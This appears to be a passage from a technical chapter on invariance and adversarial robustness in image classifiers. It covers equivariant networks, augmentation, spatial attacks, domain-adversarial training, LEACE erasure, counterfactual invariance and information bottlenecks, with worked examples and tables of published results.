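For example, a 2 by 2 image with pixel values from 0 to 1 can be written as $(a,b,c,d)$, clockwise from the top left. A clockwise quarter turn gives $(d,a,b,c)$. The task is to distinguish stripes, which have two bright pixels side by side, from diagonals, which have two bright pixels in opposite corners. The score $s = ab$ detects a stripe in the top row. For the stripe $(1,1,0,0)$, the four rotated copies score 1, 0, 0 and 0, so a threshold of 0.5 finds the stripe in only one of its four positions.

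The average is 0.25 for a stripe in any position and 0 for a diagonal, so a threshold of 0.125 separates them. Written out, it is

$$\bar s = \frac{ab + bc + cd + da}{4} = \frac{(a+c)(b+d)}{4}.$$

The list of the four scores is equivariant, because a quarter turn of the image moves each score along by one place. Averaging the scores or taking the largest ignores their order, so both results are invariant.

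These two invariant classifiers respond very differently to pixel attacks. The table gives the $\ell_\infty$ change needed to reach the threshold, with pixel values kept between 0 and 1.

| Classifier | Rotation-invariant | Top-row stripe | Diagonal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row only, threshold 0.5 | No | 0.29 | 0.5 |
| Average of four scores, threshold 0.125 | Yes | 0.29 | 0.125 |
| Largest of four scores, threshold 0.5 | Yes | 0.29 | 0.5 |

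Raising the two dark pixels of a diagonal by 0.125 slightly increases all four scores, and the average adds these increases together. Moving the threshold helps, but even with the best threshold for each, the average tolerates changes of only up to 0.17 on both kinds of image, while the largest score tolerates changes of up to 0.38.

Exact invariance does guarantee something about pixel attacks. Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2020), in *Can we have it all?*, point out that a rotation which only rearranges pixels doesn't change the $\ell_\infty$ norm of a perturbation. For an invariant classifier,

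$$h(Tx + T\delta) = h(T(x+\delta)) = h(x+\delta),$$

so an attack on the original image becomes an equally large attack on each rotated copy. All four copies are equally easy to attack, but the equation doesn't say how easy that is.

### Equivariant layers, augmentation and penalties

Averaging over an orbit requires one pass through the network for every copy. Equivariant convolutions instead build the symmetry into the layers. An ordinary convolution applies one filter at every position, so shifting the image shifts the feature map, except at the edges. A rotation-equivariant convolution also applies each filter in four orientations. Rotating the image by 90 degrees then rotates the four feature maps and changes their order. If every layer preserves this structure and the last step pools over all positions and orientations, the output is exactly invariant to quarter turns.

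Networks with equivariant layers often lack that last step. Kamath and colleagues' digit network passes its feature maps to two fully connected layers, which may respond differently to each orientation, so its invariance is approximate and depends on training.

Data augmentation, the most common method, trains an ordinary network on randomly transformed copies of the training examples, with their original labels. It works for any transformation that a computer can generate, including blur and noise. It gives only approximate invariance, because training uses a finite sample of copies and minimizes the average error over them.

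A consistency penalty compares the model's outputs on an image and its transformed copy directly. Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019), in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, study penalties such as

$$\mathcal{L}(F(x), y) + \lambda \max_{x' \in S(x)} \|F(x) - F(x')\|_2^2,$$

where $F(x)$ is the vector of logits and $S(x)$ is the set of allowed copies. Another version uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, to compare the predicted class probabilities. One can also compare internal representations in this way. The invariance would be exact if the penalty were zero at every possible input, but training only makes it small on the training images.

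Yang and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, enforcing this kind of invariance is the right way to minimise worst-case loss. They assume that images fall into separate sets, each containing versions of one underlying picture, and that the model can represent every invariant function. We can make any predictor invariant by picking one image from each set and using the predictor's output on that image for the whole set. This can't raise the worst-case loss, because the attacker could already have chosen that image.

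Yang and colleagues also prove that if the correct label has the same distribution throughout each set, the best predictor for the worst case is also a best predictor for ordinary images. Pixel budgets don't fit this theorem because the balls around different images overlap. If the output had to be constant within every ball, a chain of overlapping balls could force a classifier to give the same answer for a cow and a penguin. Rotations of up to 30 degrees around each training image also overlap, so in practice they minimise an upper bound on the loss in the theorem.

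### Average and worst transformations

A classifier can be far more accurate on a random rotation of an image than on the worst one. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, measured both for rotations of up to 30 degrees combined with shifts of up to about 10% of the image size. These transformations have only three parameters (an angle and two shifts), so the researchers could test 775 combinations per image. For worst-case accuracy, they counted an image as correct only if the classifier was right on all of them.

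| Data and training | Original images | Random transformation | Worst of 775 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 92.6% | 60.9% | 2.8% |
| CIFAR-10, random augmentation | 90.0% | 90.9% | 58.9% |
| CIFAR-10, worst-of-ten training | 91.3% | 92.4% | 69.2% |
| ImageNet, standard | 76.0% | 63.4% | 31.4% |
| ImageNet, random augmentation | 66.0% | 68.6% | 32.9% |
| ImageNet, worst-of-ten training | 76.1% | 73.2% | 52.8% |

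The augmented CIFAR-10 model looks fully invariant on the average measure because it is slightly more accurate on randomly transformed copies than on the originals. Yet for about four in ten images, at least one transformation in the grid caused an error. On MNIST, augmentation nearly closed the gap, raising worst-case accuracy from 26.0% to 95.8%.

Worst-of-ten training draws ten random transformations of each training image and trains on the one with the highest loss. Random sampling is a stronger attack here than projected gradient descent on the angle and shifts. Trying ten random transformations reduced the standard CIFAR-10 model's accuracy to 20.1%, while projected gradient descent left it at 62.7%. The loss rises and falls many times as the angle changes, so the gradient search gets stuck. Evaluating a model only with a gradient attack can therefore overstate its spatial robustness.

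Cropping does not explain the errors. When Engstrom and colleagues added a black border to the images so that no part of the picture was lost, the standard CIFAR-10 model's worst-case accuracy was still only 6.6%.

They also tried a majority vote over randomly transformed copies at test time. For the most robust CIFAR-10 model, the vote raised worst-case accuracy from 71.2% to 81.5%. This resembles averaging over an orbit but gives no exact guarantee. The copies are rotated by at most 15 degrees from the image the classifier receives, so if an attacker turns the image by 30 degrees, the vote covers angles from 15 to 45 degrees instead of from −15 to 15.

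Yang and colleagues used the same grid on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of digits from photographs of house numbers. They compared consistency penalties with G-ResNet44, a network equivariant to quarter turns, reflections and shifts.

| Training | SVHN, original | SVHN, worst | CIFAR-10, original | CIFAR-10, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.5% | 18.9% | 92.1% | 9.5% |
| Random rotations and shifts | 94.0% | 82.6% | 89.9% | 58.3% |
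| Random copy with KL penalty | 96.2% | 90.7% | 89.3% | 73.5% |
| Worst of ten, no penalty | 96.0% | 90.4% | 91.8% | 71.2% |
| Worst of ten with KL penalty | 96.1% | 92.7% | 90.4% | 77.5% |
| G-ResNet44, standard | 96.1% | 25.1% | 93.4% | 16.9% |
| G-ResNet44, random rotations | 95.1% | 84.9% | 93.1% | 71.6% |

On CIFAR-10, the penalty cut the gap between original and worst-case accuracy to 13 percentage points, compared with 32 for augmentation alone. With only one random copy per image, training with the penalty still had slightly higher worst-case accuracy than worst-of-ten training without it, and required a fraction of the computation.

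The equivariant network did poorly until its training included rotations, because the symmetry built into its layers covers only 90-degree turns and the test used turns of at most 30 degrees.

The results on SVHN also fit the second theorem. House numbers appear at many angles, and a small tilt doesn't change a digit, so invariance should help on the original images too. With worst-of-ten training and the penalty, accuracy on the original images rose from 95.5% to 96.1% on SVHN but fell by 1.7 points on CIFAR-10.

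The advantage of the penalties may be slightly overstated, because Yang and colleagues chose the penalty strength $\lambda$ based on worst-case accuracy on the test images. They report that a wide range of strengths beat training without a penalty, so this choice probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Accuracies were only slightly lower on a finer grid of 7,500 transformations.

Corruption benchmarks are also average-case tests. CIFAR-10-C, for example, applies 19 kinds of corruption, such as blur, fog and noise, at five strengths to the CIFAR-10 test images. The corrupted images are fixed in advance, so nobody chooses the corruption that is worst for a particular classifier.

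### Early tests with pixel attacks

Engstrom and colleagues found that training against pixel attacks did little to protect classifiers from worst-case rotations and shifts. $\ell_\infty$ adversarial training raised worst-case spatial accuracy from 2.8% to 6.0% on CIFAR-10 but lowered it from 26.0% to 1.2% on MNIST. Combining the two kinds of attack reduced accuracy by roughly the sum of their separate effects, which suggests that they exploit mostly different weaknesses.

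Dumont, Maggio and Montalvo (2018), in *Robustness of Rotation-Equivariant Networks to Adversarial Perturbations*, tested the other direction, whether rotation equivariance makes a network more robust to pixel attacks. They compared three kinds of rotation-equivariant network with ordinary networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The pixel attacks were the one-step fast gradient sign method and DeepFool. Both fooled the classifiers completely in almost all cases, and they conclude that equivariance adds no significant robustness to them.

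This test could have missed a moderate improvement in robustness. DeepFool keeps enlarging a perturbation until the class changes, so without a limit on length it succeeds against almost any classifier. A more robust classifier would require a longer perturbation, but Dumont and colleagues report neither that length nor a budget for the other attack. Their result still makes it unlikely that equivariance gives strong protection.

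Their spatial tests rotated images by up to 10 degrees and shifted them by up to three pixels, then measured the average share of these transformations that fooled each network. On CIFAR-10, 88.4% fooled the ordinary network and 70.1% the equivariant one. On MNIST, one equivariant design lowered the share from 6.2% to 3.4%, but another raised it to 20.5%.

The CIFAR-10 figures look too high for an average. Engstrom and colleagues found that a standard network correctly classified 88.5% of images after a random shift of up to three pixels, but in the experiments of Dumont and colleagues, such shifts fooled the ordinary network 88.8% of the time. Dumont and colleagues also found that birds were the only class the ordinary network reliably got right after a transformation, which they attribute to features of birds that hardly change under rotation. Alternatively, the network may have called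 almost every transformed image a bird, perhaps because of an error in preparing the images. The attacks would then succeed on about 90% of a ten-class test set.

### Does training for one lower the other?

Kamath and colleagues claim that spatial and pixel robustness trade off against each other. They trained ordinary and rotation-equivariant networks with random rotations, increasing the maximum angle from 0 to 180 degrees in each direction. For each network, they measured how often the predicted class stayed the same under a random rotation, and how often it did under projected gradient descent.

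On CIFAR-10, training with a wider range of rotations made predictions more stable under rotation but less stable under $\ell_\infty$ attacks with budgets of up to 0.03. Adversarial training with increasing budgets, up to 8/255, had the opposite effect. The reported pattern was the same on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

Their attack on CIFAR-10 took only ten steps, so they repeated it with up to 100 steps on two adversarially trained versions of VGG16, a standard convolutional network. The budget was 8/255.

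| Training of VGG16 | Original images | Random rotations | Attack, 10 steps | Attack, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial only | 79.6% | 32.5% | 45.1% | 43.3% |
| Adversarial with rotations of up to 180 degrees | 54.3% | 53.9% | 33.1% | 32.7% |

The extra steps lowered accuracy by less than two points, so the comparison doesn't depend on the number of steps. However, all the attacks were variants of one method, and a different method might have found more errors.

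The table also shows a large drop in accuracy on unattacked images. If every image classified correctly under the 100-step attack was also classified correctly without it, 54% of the first network's correct answers stayed correct under attack, compared with 60% of the second's. By that measure, the network trained with rotations was slightly more robust, and its lower accuracy under attack came from making more mistakes on unattacked images. Those mistakes can't explain the main trend, which is based on how many predictions stayed unchanged, whether or not they were correct. But the size of the trade-off does depend on how one measures it.

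Kamath and colleagues also prove a trade-off in an artificial model. The label $y$ is 1 or −1. One coordinate, $x_0$, equals $y$ with probability $p$ and $-y$ otherwise. Each of $d$ further coordinates has a mean of $2y/\sqrt d$ or $-2y/\sqrt d$, in a fixed pattern of signs, plus Gaussian noise with variance 1. A "rotation" shifts these $d$ coordinates in a cycle and leaves $x_0$ in place. The attacker may change every coordinate by $4/\sqrt d$, which is enough to reverse all $d$ means. Theorem 2 then says that

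$$\text{accuracy on rotated inputs} \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p}\,\bigl(1 - \text{accuracy under attack}\bigr).$$

With $p = 0.5$, accuracy on rotated inputs and accuracy under attack can't add up to more than 100%, so a classifier that is right on 97% of rotated inputs is right on at most 3% under attack. But in that case $x_0$ contains no information about the label, so all of that information is in the coordinates that the attacker can reverse.

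With $p = 0.95$, a classifier can output the sign of $x_0$. If $d$ is more than 16, the attacker can't reverse that sign, so the classifier is 95% accurate in both tests. It is also exactly invariant to the rotations. The theorem therefore limits how much accuracy a robust classifier can gain from the fragile coordinates, but doesn't show that invariance makes a classifier less robust.

The supplement to *Can we have it all?* gives a bound in the opposite direction. In this model, the attacker has a large enough budget to imitate a rotation, so a classifier with high accuracy under attack also has fairly high accuracy on rotated inputs.

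The order of training affects the trade-off in real networks. When Kamath and colleagues trained networks first for one kind of robustness and then for the other, the networks lost much of the first kind. The researchers got a better balance by attacking randomly transformed images throughout training and gradually increasing both the transformations and the attack budget.

### Reported gains from equivariance alone

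Wang, Uddin and colleagues (2025) claim in *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness* that equivariant layers make networks more robust to pixel attacks without adversarial training. They tested networks with 4 or 10 convolutional layers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. In most of their designs, only the early layers are equivariant. In the "parallel" design, for instance, the image passes through an ordinary branch and one or two equivariant branches, and the network combines the results.

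The largest gains came from a 10-layer network in which every convolution is equivariant to 90-degree rotations. On CIFAR-10, it was 65.0% accurate under projected gradient descent with a perturbation budget of 0.01, 52.4% at 0.03 and 12.5% at 0.10. An ordinary network with adversarial training scored only slightly higher, with 67.0% at 0.01 and 54.0% at 0.03.

Such a result needs strong attacks to support it. Researchers now often use AutoAttack, which *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) describes as a set of four attacks with fixed settings and automatic checks for convergence. Two are improved forms of projected gradient descent, one searches for the nearest class boundary, and one uses no gradients. The variety matters because misleading gradients can make an attack fail on a network that is not robust.

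Wang and colleagues used only two attacks, the fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent, and they don't state how many steps the latter took. They didn't run AutoAttack or any gradient-free attack. Their figures are therefore upper limits on robustness, and the true values could be much lower. The near tie with adversarial training is especially uncertain, since a weak attack could overstate one network's robustness more than the other's.

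Their theory doesn't supply the missing support. One theorem shows that the gradient of the class margin has the same length at every rotated copy of an image. Like the equation for rotated attacks above, this makes the copies equally vulnerable but doesn't limit how vulnerable they are. A second theorem splits a perturbation into parts along and perpendicular to the orbit, and states that the gradient changes little along the orbit. But the orbit under quarter turns is four separate images, so there is no direction along it and every small perturbation is perpendicular. Wang and colleagues acknowledge in the proof that equivariance doesn't constrain perpendicular perturbations.

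The results for the other designs also suggest that equivariance isn't the whole explanation. The best of the partly equivariant designs joins the outputs of an ordinary, a rotation-equivariant and a scale-equivariant branch. Another design has the same three branches but adds their outputs with learned weights. With 10 layers, its accuracy fell below 15% under the one-step attack and almost to zero under projected gradient descent at the larger budgets.

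Wang and colleagues also attacked the corrupted images of CIFAR-10-C, with budgets from 0.01 to 0.04. The resulting accuracies reflect both corruption and attack, so they aren't comparable with ordinary scores on that benchmark. At a budget of 0.01, the ordinary network was 7.3% accurate on average, and the parallel design with only a rotation-equivariant branch reached 13.6%. The other three equivariant designs scored about 3%, including the three-branch design that had been the most robust of the five networks on uncorrupted images.

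## Removing nuisance information from a representation

The methods in the last section need transformed copies of each image. A program can rotate a photograph, but nobody can compute how a chest X-ray would have looked if a different hospital had taken it. If the designer has records of which hospital took each X-ray, they can use them to remove hospital information from the representation. Without such records, the designer can limit the total amount of information in the representation, in the hope that this removes nuisance information.

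### Training against a nuisance classifier

Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, train an encoder against a classifier that tries to recover the nuisance. Their nuisance is the domain, meaning the collection that an example comes from. Suppose a company has film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative" and wants to classify book reviews, for which it has no labels. The readout $f$ learns to predict the verdict from the representation of a film review. A domain classifier $q$ learns to predict from the same representation whether the review is about a film or a book. With $n$ for the domain, training solves

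$$\min_{g,f}\,\max_{q}\;\mathcal{L}_{\text{label}}\big(f(g(x)),y\big)-\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{domain}}\big(q(g(x)),n\big).$$

Training adjusts the domain classifier to reduce its own loss, and adjusts the encoder to increase that loss while reducing the label loss. The number $\lambda$ sets how much weight the encoder's training gives to hiding the domain.

An ordinary training program can do this with one extra component, the gradient reversal layer, which *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) also describes. The layer sits between the encoder and the domain classifier and passes the representation forward unchanged. During backpropagation, it multiplies the gradient of the domain loss by $-\lambda$ before the gradient reaches the encoder, so a step that would have made the domain easier to predict makes it harder.

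"Adversarial" here means that the encoder is trained against the domain classifier. Training does not involve perturbing inputs, and the objective does not account for the worst-case small change to a review.

The method comes from a bound on the error in the new domain. Apart from terms that shrink with more data, the bound is the sum of the error on film reviews, a distance between the two domains, and a constant $C$. The distance is zero if no classifier of the permitted kind can tell the domains apart. Ganin and colleagues estimate it as $2(1-2\epsilon)$, where $\epsilon$ is the error rate of a trained domain classifier, so an error of 50% gives a distance of 0. The constant is at least the lowest total error that any single classifier achieves on the two domains.

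The constant $C$ depends on the representation, and it can't be measured during training without labels for the book reviews. Suppose the encoder gives positive film reviews the same representations as negative book reviews, and vice versa. If both verdicts are equally common in both domains, the domain classifier does no better than chance, and the readout can still classify every film review correctly, but it will then misclassify every book review. The bound still holds because $C$ is at least 1 in this case.

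A domain classifier's failure is also weak evidence that the information is gone, since a better classifier might succeed. The independence cross-entropy loss of Jacobsen and colleagues similarly trains a network against a classifier. After this training, a classifier could still identify the digit 72% of the time from the variables meant to exclude it.

### Linear erasure in closed form

If the aim is only to stop linear predictors, no contest is necessary. *LEACE* (2023), short for least-squares concept erasure, gives a formula that removes a labelled concept from a finished representation. Let $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ be the mean and covariance of the representation $z$, and let $\Sigma_{zn}$ be the covariance between $z$ and the nuisance label $n$. If $\Sigma$ is invertible, the erased representation is

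$$r(z) = z - W^{-1}PW(z-\mu), \qquad W = \Sigma^{-1/2},$$

where $P$ is the perpendicular projection onto the columns of $W\Sigma_{zn}$. Multiplying by $W$ rescales the data so that they vary equally in all directions. $P$ then picks out the part that varies with the nuisance, $W^{-1}$ returns it to the original scale, and the formula subtracts it.

After this step, the mean representation is the same for every value of the nuisance. *LEACE* proves that equal means are necessary and sufficient to stop every linear predictor of the nuisance from doing better than a constant guess, under any convex loss. Sufficiency follows from convexity. The average loss within a group is at least the loss at the group's average prediction. For a linear predictor, the average prediction is the prediction at the group's mean. If all groups have the same mean, they have the same average prediction, and a constant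 guess with that value does at least as well.

Many linear maps equalise the means, and LEACE is the one that changes the representation least, measured by mean squared distance. Suppose $z$ has two coordinates with mean 0, variance 1 and covariance 0.5, and only $z_1$ varies with the nuisance. LEACE replaces $z_1$ with $0.5z_2$, the best linear prediction of $z_1$ from $z_2$. The mean squared change is 0.75, compared with 1 for setting $z_1$ to zero.

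Changes in $z_1$, however large, have no effect on any readout of $(0.5z_2, z_2)$. But the map stretches changes in $z_2$ by a factor of $\sqrt{1.25} \approx 1.12$. So erasure can remove sensitivity to one direction while slightly increasing sensitivity to another.

A nonlinear predictor can sometimes identify the nuisance variable even when the representation has the same mean for every value of that variable. For example, suppose a coordinate is always 2 or $-2$ for X-rays from one hospital and 1 or $-1$ for those from another, with both signs equally common. Both means are zero, but the coordinate's absolute value identifies the hospital every time.

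A nonlinear predictor can still recover an attribute from a trained encoder's representation after LEACE has been applied to remove it. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied LEACE to four image encoders and 85 pairs of yes-or-no attributes of celebrity photographs, such as smiling and high cheekbones. The paper measured recovery by AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a random example with the attribute above a random one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. A linear predictor fitted to the erased data scored exactly 0.5 on those data, as the theorem requires, and averaged 0.54 to 0.55 on new photographs. A small neural network averaged 0.86 to 0.90 on the same new photographs.

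Other linear erasers share this limit. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) compares LEACE with RLACE, an earlier method that finds its linear map by optimizing it against a linear predictor. Even if the linear predictor can no longer recover the erased information, a nonlinear one might.

### When the nuisance predicts the label

Nuisance information is harder to remove when it is associated with the label. Suppose cows and penguins are equally common, and a classifier can use two features of each photograph to tell them apart. A horn detector is right 80% of the time. The background is right 90% of the time in the training data, because most cows stand on grass and most penguins on snow. The two features' errors are independent.

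The most accurate classifier for the training data follows the background whenever the features disagree, so it simply follows the background and is right 90% of the time. A classifier that uses only the horn detector is right 80% of the time. In a new collection where the background points to the right animal only 30% of the time, the accuracies are:

| Classifier | Training distribution | After the shift |
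|---|---|---|
| Uses both features | 90% | 30% |
| Uses only the horn detector | 80% | 80% |

Removing the background costs ten percentage points at first and gains fifty after the shift. If the background had stayed right more than 80% of the time, removing it would have been a mistake. (The table says nothing about attacks on the horn detector, which may itself be easy to fool.)

The horn classifier ignores the background, but its outputs are associated with the background. It outputs "cow" for $0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 74\%$ of photographs on grass, where 90% of the animals are cows, and for 26% of those on snow. A training method that requires outputs to be independent of the background would count this as a violation. To meet that requirement, a classifier would have to output "cow" equally often on both backgrounds, which would limit its accuracy with these two features to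 about 57% on the training distribution.

### Counterfactual invariance

The right demand in this example is that the same cow gets the same output on either background. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, call this counterfactual invariance. Let $x(n)$ be the input as it would have been if the nuisance had taken the value $n$ and everything else had been left alone. A classifier is counterfactually invariant if

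$$h(x(n)) = h(x(n')) \quad \text{for all } n, n',$$

except perhaps on a set of inputs with probability zero.

Ordinary data can't show whether this holds, since they contain each cow on only one background. But Veitch and colleagues prove that a counterfactually invariant classifier must satisfy a condition that ordinary data can reveal. Which condition it is depends on how the data came about:

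- If the label affects the input, the output must be independent of the nuisance among examples with the same label.
- If the input affects the label, and a hidden common cause links the label to the nuisance, the output must be independent of the nuisance overall.

Animal photographs belong to the first case, because the animal determines what the picture looks like. The horn detector outputs "cow" for 80% of cows on grass and 80% of cows on snow. Predicting how many "helpful" votes a product review gets is an example of the second case, because people vote after reading the text and the text affects their votes. The nuisance here is the review's sentiment. Book reviews may be both more positive and more likely to get votes, which would link sentiment to votes through the type of product.

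In a third case, the input affects the label, but the way the data were selected links the label to the nuisance. The condition is then the same as for animal photographs, provided that the nuisance has no real bearing on the label.

Veitch and colleagues turn each condition into a penalty on the distance between the output distributions for different values of the nuisance. The "conditional" penalty compares these distributions within each label, and the "marginal" penalty compares them regardless of label. They tested both penalties by fine-tuning BERT, a language model, to classify text.

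In one test, they planted an artificial nuisance in clothing reviews by altering the words "the" and "a" in some of them, and trained the model to predict the review's score. The score determines what people write, so the conditional penalty is the right one. With that penalty, switching the planted words changed as few as 1.4% of predictions, compared with 2.8% at best for the marginal penalty. The strongest settings of the marginal penalty also reduced accuracy a lot. In a second test, they trained the model to predict whether a product was clothing, with sentiment as the nuisance, and swapped positive adjectives for negative ones. The marginal penalty made the model more sensitive to these swaps than using no penalty.

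They also varied the link between sentiment and label after training, as in the cow example. In the training data, the two agreed in only 30% of reviews. When they agreed in 80% of test reviews, the model trained without a penalty did worse than chance at predicting helpfulness. Models trained with the matching penalty were somewhat less accurate than the unpenalized model on data like the training data, but more accurate after the shift.

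Neither penalty guarantees counterfactual invariance, because both compare distributions of outputs, not outputs for two versions of the same text. The adjective swaps are also a limited set of changes that a person chose in advance. They measure sensitivity to sentiment words, but an attacker could choose different words.

### Erasure and diagnosis

The same conflict affects LEACE. Its formula doesn't use the label $y$, so it equalises the two groups' overall means even when the groups contain different proportions of each label. He and colleagues prove that if label and nuisance are associated, and the groups have equal means both overall and within each label, then no linear readout can tell the labels apart by their mean scores.

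The main example uses 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The label is pneumothorax (air around the lung that can make it collapse), and the nuisance is a chest tube, a common treatment for it. About 88% of the X-rays with a tube show pneumothorax, compared with 11% of those without.

Suppose a linear score averages 1 for X-rays with pneumothorax and 0 for the rest, whether or not there is a tube. It then averages 0.88 for X-rays with a tube and 0.11 for those without. Erasure that makes these two means equal must remove the difference of 0.77. If it does so by lowering the score of every X-ray with a tube by 0.77, X-rays with both pneumothorax and a tube average only 0.23, not far above the average of 0 for X-rays with neither.

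He and colleagues propose a variant that equalises the means only among X-rays with the same diagnosis. The table shows results for one medical encoder on new patients. The first three rows show how well a linear readout detects pneumothorax, and the last shows how well an attacker who knows the diagnosis can detect the tube.

| AUROC | No erasure | LEACE | Erasure within each diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
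| Pneumothorax, all X-rays | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax without a tube | 0.886 | 0.808 | 0.854 |
| Pneumothorax with a tube | 0.949 | 0.614 | 0.887 |
| Chest tube, given the diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

(The second and third rows compare these patients with patients who have neither pneumothorax nor a tube.)

LEACE harmed the detection of treated patients most, as the calculation suggests. The variant avoided most of this harm and hid the tube about equally well, though neither method hid it completely. When a small neural network replaced the linear readout, LEACE reduced performance only from 0.918 to 0.897, so the representation still contained the diagnosis in a form that a linear readout couldn't use.

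The variant's advantage depends on a strong association between label and nuisance. Most of the celebrity attributes had a weak one, and across all 85 pairs the reduction in harm was not statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests. The X-ray result comes from a single label-nuisance pair, with only about 170 X-rays showing a tube but no pneumothorax.

Another method uses the recorded tube status to subtract the average difference between X-rays with and without a tube from each representation. This made the tube easier to detect for a neural network given the diagnosis, raising its AUROC by 0.07 to 0.14 across three encoders. In the animal example, the average difference between photographs on grass and on snow is largely the difference between cows and penguins. Subtracting it makes a cow on grass look less like a cow than the same animal on snow, so a network given the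 label "cow" can detect the background more easily.

### Several training environments

Invariant risk minimization, a method by Arjovsky and colleagues, uses data from several environments, such as photographs from several countries, instead of labels for the nuisance. It searches for a representation for which the same readout is best in every environment. If the background predicts the class correctly 90% of the time in one country and 70% in another, the best readout from it differs between the two, so the method discards it. The method keeps the horn detector because it is correct 80% of the time in both countries.

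The method fails when the environments don't differ in the right way. If the background predicts the label correctly 90% of the time in both countries, it passes the test, just as the horns do. Combinations of nuisances can pass too. Suppose the label $y$ is $1$ or $-1$, and two nuisance coordinates have Gaussian noise of variance 1. Their means are $2y$ and $y$ in one country, and $y$ and $2y$ in the other. Neither coordinate is stable, but their sum has mean $3y$ in both countries and may have a different mean in a third.

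It can also reject a useful feature. If cows make up half the animals in one country and a fifth in another, a positive horn score means an 80% chance of a cow in the first and a 50% chance in the second. The best readout of the score therefore differs between the countries, although horns are evidence of a cow in both. Veitch and colleagues, whose theory covers the case where the label affects the input, point out that the approach of Arjovsky and colleagues excludes it.

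### Sufficient and minimal representations

All these methods need someone to name the nuisance or collect environments in which it changes, but compression does not. Achille and Soatto call a representation $z$ sufficient for the label $y$ if it contains as much information about the label as the input $x$ does, $I(z;y) = I(x;y)$. Among sufficient representations, a minimal one contains the least information about the input, $I(z;x)$.

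The information bottleneck objective, which Tishby and colleagues introduced in 1999, trades these two aims off:

$$\min_{p(z\mid x)}\; H(y\mid z) + \beta\, I(z;x).$$

The first term is the uncertainty about the label that remains once $z$ is known, and the second penalises all the information $z$ contains about the input. The encoder here draws $z$ at random from a distribution $p(z\mid x)$. A deterministic encoder with real-valued outputs usually has infinite $I(z;x)$, which would make the penalty useless.

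Achille and Soatto prove that compression removes nuisance information. A nuisance in their sense is independent of the label, and for any such nuisance and any sufficient representation,

$$I(z;n) \le I(z;x) - I(x;y).$$

The right-hand side is the surplus, the information about the input beyond what the label requires.

The proof takes three steps. The encoder sees the label and the nuisance only through $x$, so it can't know more about the pair than it knows about $x$:

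$$I(z;x) \ge I(z;\,y,n) = I(z;n) + I(z;y\mid n).$$

Since $y$ and $n$ are independent, knowing $n$ can't reduce the information $z$ contains about $y$, so $I(z;y\mid n) \ge I(z;y)$. And since $z$ is sufficient, $I(z;y) = I(x;y)$. Substituting and rearranging gives the bound.

For example, if cows and penguins are equally common and every photograph makes clear which one it shows, $I(x;y)$ is 1 bit. A sufficient representation with 3 bits about the photograph can contain at most 2 bits about any nuisance, and one with exactly 1 bit contains none. Achille and Soatto also prove that there is always some nuisance about which the representation contains close to the maximum amount of information, and exactly the maximum if the input determines the label.

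They conclude that anything that reduces the information passed between layers, such as pooling or random noise, makes the later layers less informative about nuisances, as long as those layers remain sufficient for the task. A layer that discards information about the cow along with the grass can't be used to recognize the cow.

The bound doesn't apply to the background when the background is associated with the label. If the background indicates the correct animal 90% of the time, even a representation that contains only the correct label has about 0.53 bits of information about the background. The same association made the horn classifier look as if it used the grass.

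### An average guarantee

Mutual information is an average over all inputs, so a small value allows rare failures. Suppose a classifier gives the wrong answer whenever a photograph contains a particular sticker, and one photograph in a million does. The presence of the sticker has an entropy of

$$10^{-6}\log_2 10^6 + (1-10^{-6})\log_2\frac{1}{1-10^{-6}} \approx 0.00002 \text{ bits}.$$

No representation can contain more than about 0.00002 bits of information about the sticker, so a surplus of that size is enough to record every sticker perfectly. A test on 10,000 random photographs has about a 1% chance of including a sticker, but an attacker can add one to any photograph. If the sticker fits within the perturbation budget, the classifier is not robust on any photograph, even though the bound implies that it is almost perfectly invariant.

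A representation can contain no information about a nuisance and still change when the nuisance changes. Suppose a photographer tosses one coin to decide whether to use the flash and another to decide which way the animal faces. Let $z$ be 1 if the coins agree and 0 otherwise. Knowing $z$ doesn't help us guess whether the flash was used, so $I(z;n) = 0$, but switching the flash while the animal faces the same way always changes $z$. Achille and Soatto (2017) make this distinction in *A Separation Principle for Control in the Age of Deep Learning*, where they require invariants to be "uninformative, not constant".

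Their bound limits this problem when we count both coins as a single nuisance. The representation contains a full bit about the pair, so its surplus is at least one bit. Training against a classifier that predicts only the flash would miss this information.

### Claims that bottlenecks resist attacks

Researchers have nevertheless reported that bottleneck models resist adversarial attacks. Nobody can compute $I(z;x)$ exactly for a large network, so these models minimise an upper bound on it. The variational information bottleneck, or VIB, uses the loss

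$$\mathbb{E}\left[-\log q(y\mid z) + \beta\log\frac{p(z\mid x)}{q(z)}\right],$$

where $q(y\mid z)$ is the readout and $q(z)$ is a fixed Gaussian distribution. The second term penalises the encoder for making the representations of particular images differ from that common distribution. A later version, the conditional entropy bottleneck or CEB, uses a separate distribution for each class and so penalises only differences between images of the same class.

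In 2020, Fischer and Alemi reported that CEB models did better than adversarially trained ones under projected gradient descent, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary images. This would have been a remarkable result, because the CEB models were trained without any attacks. *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models* (Korshunova, Stutz and colleagues, 2021) tested whether the models were robust or just hard to attack by following gradients.

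### Gradient obfuscation

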